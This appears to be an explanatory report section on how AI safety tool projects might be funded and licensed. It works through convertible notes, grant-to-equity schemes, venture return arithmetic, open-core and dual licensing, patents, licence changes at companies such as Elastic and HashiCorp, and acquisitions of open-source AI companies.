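A new safety project can seldom rely on a bank loan, because banks want evidence that the borrower can repay. A nonprofit with a signed government contract might borrow against it to pay staff until the government pays. A nonprofit that pledged its code as collateral instead could lose control of the tool if it missed payments.

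A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when the company next sells some. It is quick to arrange because the lender and founders don't have to agree on the company's value straight away. The lender usually gets a discount on the shares for taking the risk early. Suppose someone lends £500,000 at a 20% discount, and new investors later pay £1 a share. The lender pays 80p, so she gets 625,000 shares, while new investors would get 500,000 for the same money. A charity can't use an ordinary convertible note because it has no shares to give the lender.

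Customers get no formal vote, but sales can leave an organisation less independent than any other source of funding if one customer buys most of the product. Transluce earns about a fifth of its funding from sales, so losing one customer would probably hurt it less than losing its main donor.

### Grants that could become shares

Under Hobbhahn's proposal, money for an early exploration would later become shares or a donation, depending on the legal form the founders chose. He doesn't explain in his essay how this would work legally.

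Suppose a foundation wants to give two founders £300,000. If a charity acting as their fiscal sponsor accepts the money as a donation, it becomes charitable property, and the foundation can't later exchange it for shares in the founders' own company. If the founders instead set up a company to receive the money, the foundation might get shares in return, so the payment isn't an ordinary gift.

The founders could start with a company and borrow the £300,000 through a convertible note. If they decided to sell a product, the note would convert into shares. If they decided to run a nonprofit, the foundation would cancel the debt, and the company would transfer its code and remaining money to a new charity. The founders would have to promise this transfer at the start, or they could keep valuable code in the company while claiming to have chosen the nonprofit.

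They should also agree at the start what the shares will cost. Otherwise, the foundation could demand a large stake once it knew the tool had customers. For example, they could agree that the £300,000 would buy 5% of any company the founders started.

The prospect of owning 5% might lead the funder to favour a company over a nonprofit. In October 2026, Coefficient said that, by default, it and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. According to Manifund, the charity estimates on its own page that the total will probably be hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A funder that gave away its shares would have much less reason to push founders towards forming a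 company, though the founders' own shares could still influence their choice.

Several programmes offer part of what Hobbhahn wants. Catalyze Impact ran an incubator in the winter of 2024–25 that accepted both nonprofit and for-profit founders. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 in about four weeks and can sometimes fund companies. Halcyon Futures gives nonprofits up to $3 million and typically invests up to $5 million in companies. Founders can approach these funders before choosing between the two forms, but would usually have to choose before receiving a large amount.

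### What investors would need from an £18 million tool

Suppose a team needs £18 million to build and run a monitoring tool for three years. ARIA had offered the same amount for its nonprofit, on condition that applicants found another 20% elsewhere. If this team instead raises the £18 million by selling 20% of a new company, the whole company is valued at £90 million, including the new money.

If one in five of the investors' companies succeeds and the other four return nothing, a tenfold return on the successful one only doubles the investors' money overall. They will therefore want a realistic chance that their £18 million becomes £180 million. If they still own 20% when they sell, the company must be worth £900 million. But a growing company usually has to sell more shares, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the investors' stake falls to 10%, the company must be worth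 £1.8 billion.

The value of a software company depends on its growth and profits, and can change a lot from year to year. If buyers are paying ten times annual sales, a company would need sales of £90 million a year to be worth £900 million, or £180 million to be worth £1.8 billion. If each customer pays £50,000 a year, it would need 1,800 customers for the lower value and 3,600 for the higher.

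If work on the tool costs £6 million a year, only 120 customers would be needed to cover it, excluding the cost of finding and supporting them. The investors need 30 times as many. The company could therefore have a useful tool, satisfied customers and enough income to maintain the tool, and still be a failure for its investors.

Investors usually also have a right to get their money back first when a company is sold. If the company sold for £30 million, they could take £18 million and leave £12 million for the founders and staff. A simple 20% share would have given them £6 million and left £24 million. This makes a modest sale less attractive to the founders, so they have more reason to keep trying to grow the company.

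An open licence raises the number of users the company needs. If only 5% of the organisations that use the tool pay for it, and the rest run the free version on their own computers, the company needs 20 organisations using the tool for each one that pays.

| Value the company must reach | Annual sales | Users needed if all of them pay | Users needed if 5% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900 million | £90 million | 1,800 | 36,000 |
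| £1.8 billion | £180 million | 3,600 | 72,000 |

The free version would attract people who would never have bought the tool, and some of them might pay later. But it would have to bring in 20 times as many users to make up for those who don't pay. The company could instead charge the paying customers more. If 500 of its 10,000 users paid, it would need £360,000 a year from each of those 500 to reach £180 million.

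These numbers are possible for a tool that every business with AI agents might use. LangChain makes open-source software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a separate product for testing and monitoring them. It raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, according to TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*. LangChain says that more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern agents on LangSmith. A tool that only frontier laboratories need is a much worse prospect. Even if there were twenty such laboratories, each would have to pay £9 million a year for the company to reach £180 million.

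Donations could reduce the growth that investors require. If donors paid £12 million of the cost, the team could raise the other £6 million by selling 20% of a company worth £30 million. After the same dilution, the company would have to be worth £600 million to return ten times the investment, with sales of £60 million a year and 1,200 paying customers. A charity can't give money just to make investors richer, but it could pay for a version that everyone may use. The open licence might therefore help the team raise the £12 million from donors, even though it puts investors off.

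### What investors check before they pay

Investors want to know that the company owns what it plans to sell. Their lawyers ask for signed transfers of intellectual property from founders and contractors, check whether a university or former employer has a claim, and search the code for components under copyleft licences that might require the company to share its own source code.

Past grants can also restrict a team's choice of licence. The Foresight Institute's programme for AI safety and science projects, which closed to applicants in October 2026, typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 and required recipients to make all the funded work open source. A team that accepted $50,000 at the start might later be unable to give investors exclusive rights to its most important method. Founders who may want investment would benefit from reading these terms before accepting even a small grant.

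A company that releases its code under an open licence still owns its copyright and can charge for support, a hosted service or new features. But it can't stop a competitor from selling the version it has already released. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is explicitly irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't contain that word, though a company would find it very hard to withdraw permission from people who had already relied on it. An investor therefore has to ask whether customers would stay if Amazon or Microsoft offered the same tool at a lower price.

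A patent is less useful to a company once it releases the code under Apache 2.0, because the licence also lets users of that code use the company's patents on it. The company could still sue a competitor who wrote a different program using the same method, but the competitor could usually avoid this by starting with the free code.

A safety condition worries investors mainly because it reduces the number of customers. If 40% of the businesses that would otherwise buy the tool refused the condition, the company would have to interest 6,000 businesses in the tool to make 3,600 sales. Investors would also be taking a legal risk, because the company's lawyers couldn't say with confidence whether a court would enforce the condition.

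The condition can also make the company harder to sell. The most likely buyer for a good monitor may be an AI laboratory that doesn't follow the required practices. If a nonprofit owned the tool and could withdraw the company's licence, a laboratory that bought the company might have to change how it tested all its models to keep the licence, so it would probably offer less or look for another monitor.

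The founders could reassure investors by keeping the right to waive the condition. But the first large customer that objected would ask for a waiver, and the investors would want the company to agree. If the founders want the condition to last, they have to give somebody else control over it, which will put off many investors. An exception is a condition that customers are willing to pay for. In the Tally example, hospitals wanted proof of safe practice, so a certificate could increase sales. A law that required outside audits could have a similar effect.

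### Selling software that people can have for free

LangChain's business is open core. Developers can build agents with its free software, and some of their employers then buy LangSmith to see what the agents are doing. The company has to decide which features to charge for. If it charges for the part that catches dangerous actions, users of the free version are less safe. Charging for features that mainly help large companies, such as linking the tool to their staff login systems, would do less harm, but enough customers would have to be willing to pay for them.

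Under dual licensing, a company offers the same code for free under a copyleft licence and for a fee under a commercial one. A business that doesn't want to share its own changes can buy the commercial licence. MySQL AB used this approach for its database software, and Sun Microsystems bought the company for about $1 billion in 2008. Google's ban on AGPL code would give a company using this approach an opportunity to sell its commercial version. The company has to ask outside contributors to sign an agreement giving it the right to relicense their work. It also can't sell an exception to the MIT licence, because that licence already lets people keep their changes private.

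A hosted service is often the simplest way to earn money from an openly licensed safety tool. Customers pay the maker to run the tool, update it and store the results, while anyone with enough engineers can run a copy for free. But other companies can host it too, perhaps at a lower price. Some customers also won't send transcripts of their agents' work to an outside company, so they may prefer the free copy however good the service is.

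Investors can also learn about a company from its open code. In *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?* (2021), Conti, Peukert and Roche linked about 160,000 US start-ups to their GitHub activity. They compared similar companies and found that a start-up became substantially more likely to raise money after joining the site. The open code might not be the whole reason, because a company may join GitHub when it has just hired good engineers or started a promising product. Still, thousands of outside users are evidence that an investor can check before the company has any paying customers.

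Patents can have a similar effect. An investor can't easily judge a new monitoring method, but a patent application shows that the company has something specific to describe and was willing to pay to protect it. Hsu and Ziedonis (2013), in *Resources as Dual Sources of Advantage*, studied 370 US semiconductor start-ups with venture investors. Doubling a company's patent applications was associated with a valuation about 28% higher. Companies with more applications may have had better technology, though, and the result may not apply to software, which is very different from chips.

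*What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) separates the effect of a patent from the quality of the company that gets it. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, and some examiners approve more than others, so a start-up with a lenient examiner is more likely to get a patent regardless of how good the company is. Start-ups that won their first patent because of a lenient examiner had 80% higher sales growth five years later on average, and found it easier to raise money from venture investors, banks and the stock market.

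Software companies seem to value patents less than these results might suggest. When Graham and colleagues surveyed young US technology companies in 2008, software executives ranked being first to market as the best way to gain an advantage over competitors, and patents last. A safety start-up might reasonably patent one important method and publish the rest of its code, but the patent is unlikely to make up for having few customers.

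### Companies that later closed their licences

A start-up can release its code to attract users and then use a more restrictive licence for later versions. MongoDB did this with its database in 2018. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis followed in 2021, 2023 and 2024. They mainly wanted to stop competitors, including large cloud companies, from selling services based on their code.

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis could not take back the versions they had already released under open licences. Amazon used Elastic's last open version to start a competing project, OpenSearch. Other developers did the same with HashiCorp's Terraform and with Redis, and the Linux Foundation now hosts both of those competing projects. Elastic and Redis later returned to open-source licensing by adding the AGPL as an option.

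It isn't clear that the restrictions made these businesses more valuable. In 2024 Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk compared the financial results of several companies before and after they changed their licences, and found no clear link between the change and better results. IBM still agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion less than a year after HashiCorp changed its licence.

An irrevocable licence therefore protects the users of a safety tool from its later owners only if someone can maintain the old version. Amazon could afford to do that for a popular search engine, but a few safety researchers might not be able to maintain a monitor that needed constant updates. A nonprofit that expected to keep the tool open could set money aside for this maintenance, while a company's investors would have little reason to fund a future competitor.

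### When somebody buys an open-source company

Investors can make money from a company with open code if another company wants its users and staff. Three recent deals were for companies whose main software anyone could already copy. In one, the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026, seven months after Langfuse had put its product features under the MIT licence. In another, OpenAI agreed in March to buy Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool that businesses use to attack and test their own AI applications. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) mentions the Promptfoo deal as part of a busy market for AI security companies.

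The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed a price of $12.93 billion for its purchase of Hugging Face and had promised to leave the site open. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. Much of its best-known software is under Apache 2.0, so Nvidia didn't need to buy the company to use it. But copying the code wouldn't have given a competitor the website where developers share their models, the staff who run it or its very large number of regular users.

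The sale is strong evidence that a permissive licence doesn't make a company worthless to investors. It is weaker evidence about a small safety tool, which is unlikely to have so many users. It also shows why investors' success can conflict with independence. Anyone can keep using Hugging Face's published code whatever Nvidia does, but Nvidia's promise about the website isn't a licence, and users can't copy the whole community. Promptfoo's users face a more direct conflict, because a company that develops AI models agreed to buy a tool that people use to find faults in such models.

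A charity can't use the hope of a sale to raise money, because no backer could keep a share of the price.

The choices of structure and licence therefore affect each other. In the table, "open" includes both permissive and copyleft licences, and "company" includes public benefit corporations.

| Legal form | Licence | Likely funders | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Closed | Customers, and donors who think the tool is dangerous to release | Donors may prefer a tool that everyone can use |
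| Nonprofit | Open | Foundations and governments | Users have little reason to pay for maintenance |
| Nonprofit | Safety-conditioned | Donors who want to change developers' behaviour | US rules on public access may limit the condition |
| Company | Closed | Venture investors and customers | The market has to be very large |
| Company | Open | Investors who expect to sell hosting or extra features, and some foundations | Most users may never pay |
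| Company | Safety-conditioned | Mission-driven investors, and customers who want certified suppliers | Other customers and possible buyers may refuse the condition |
| Nonprofit that licenses its tool to a company | Closed | Donors for the nonprofit and investors for the company | Investors want the company to own the tool |
| Nonprofit that licenses its tool to a company | Open | Donors for the tool and investors for paid services | Competitors can sell the same services |
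| Nonprofit that licenses its tool to a company | Safety-conditioned | Donors, and investors who accept the nonprofit's control | The company could lose the tool that its business depends on |
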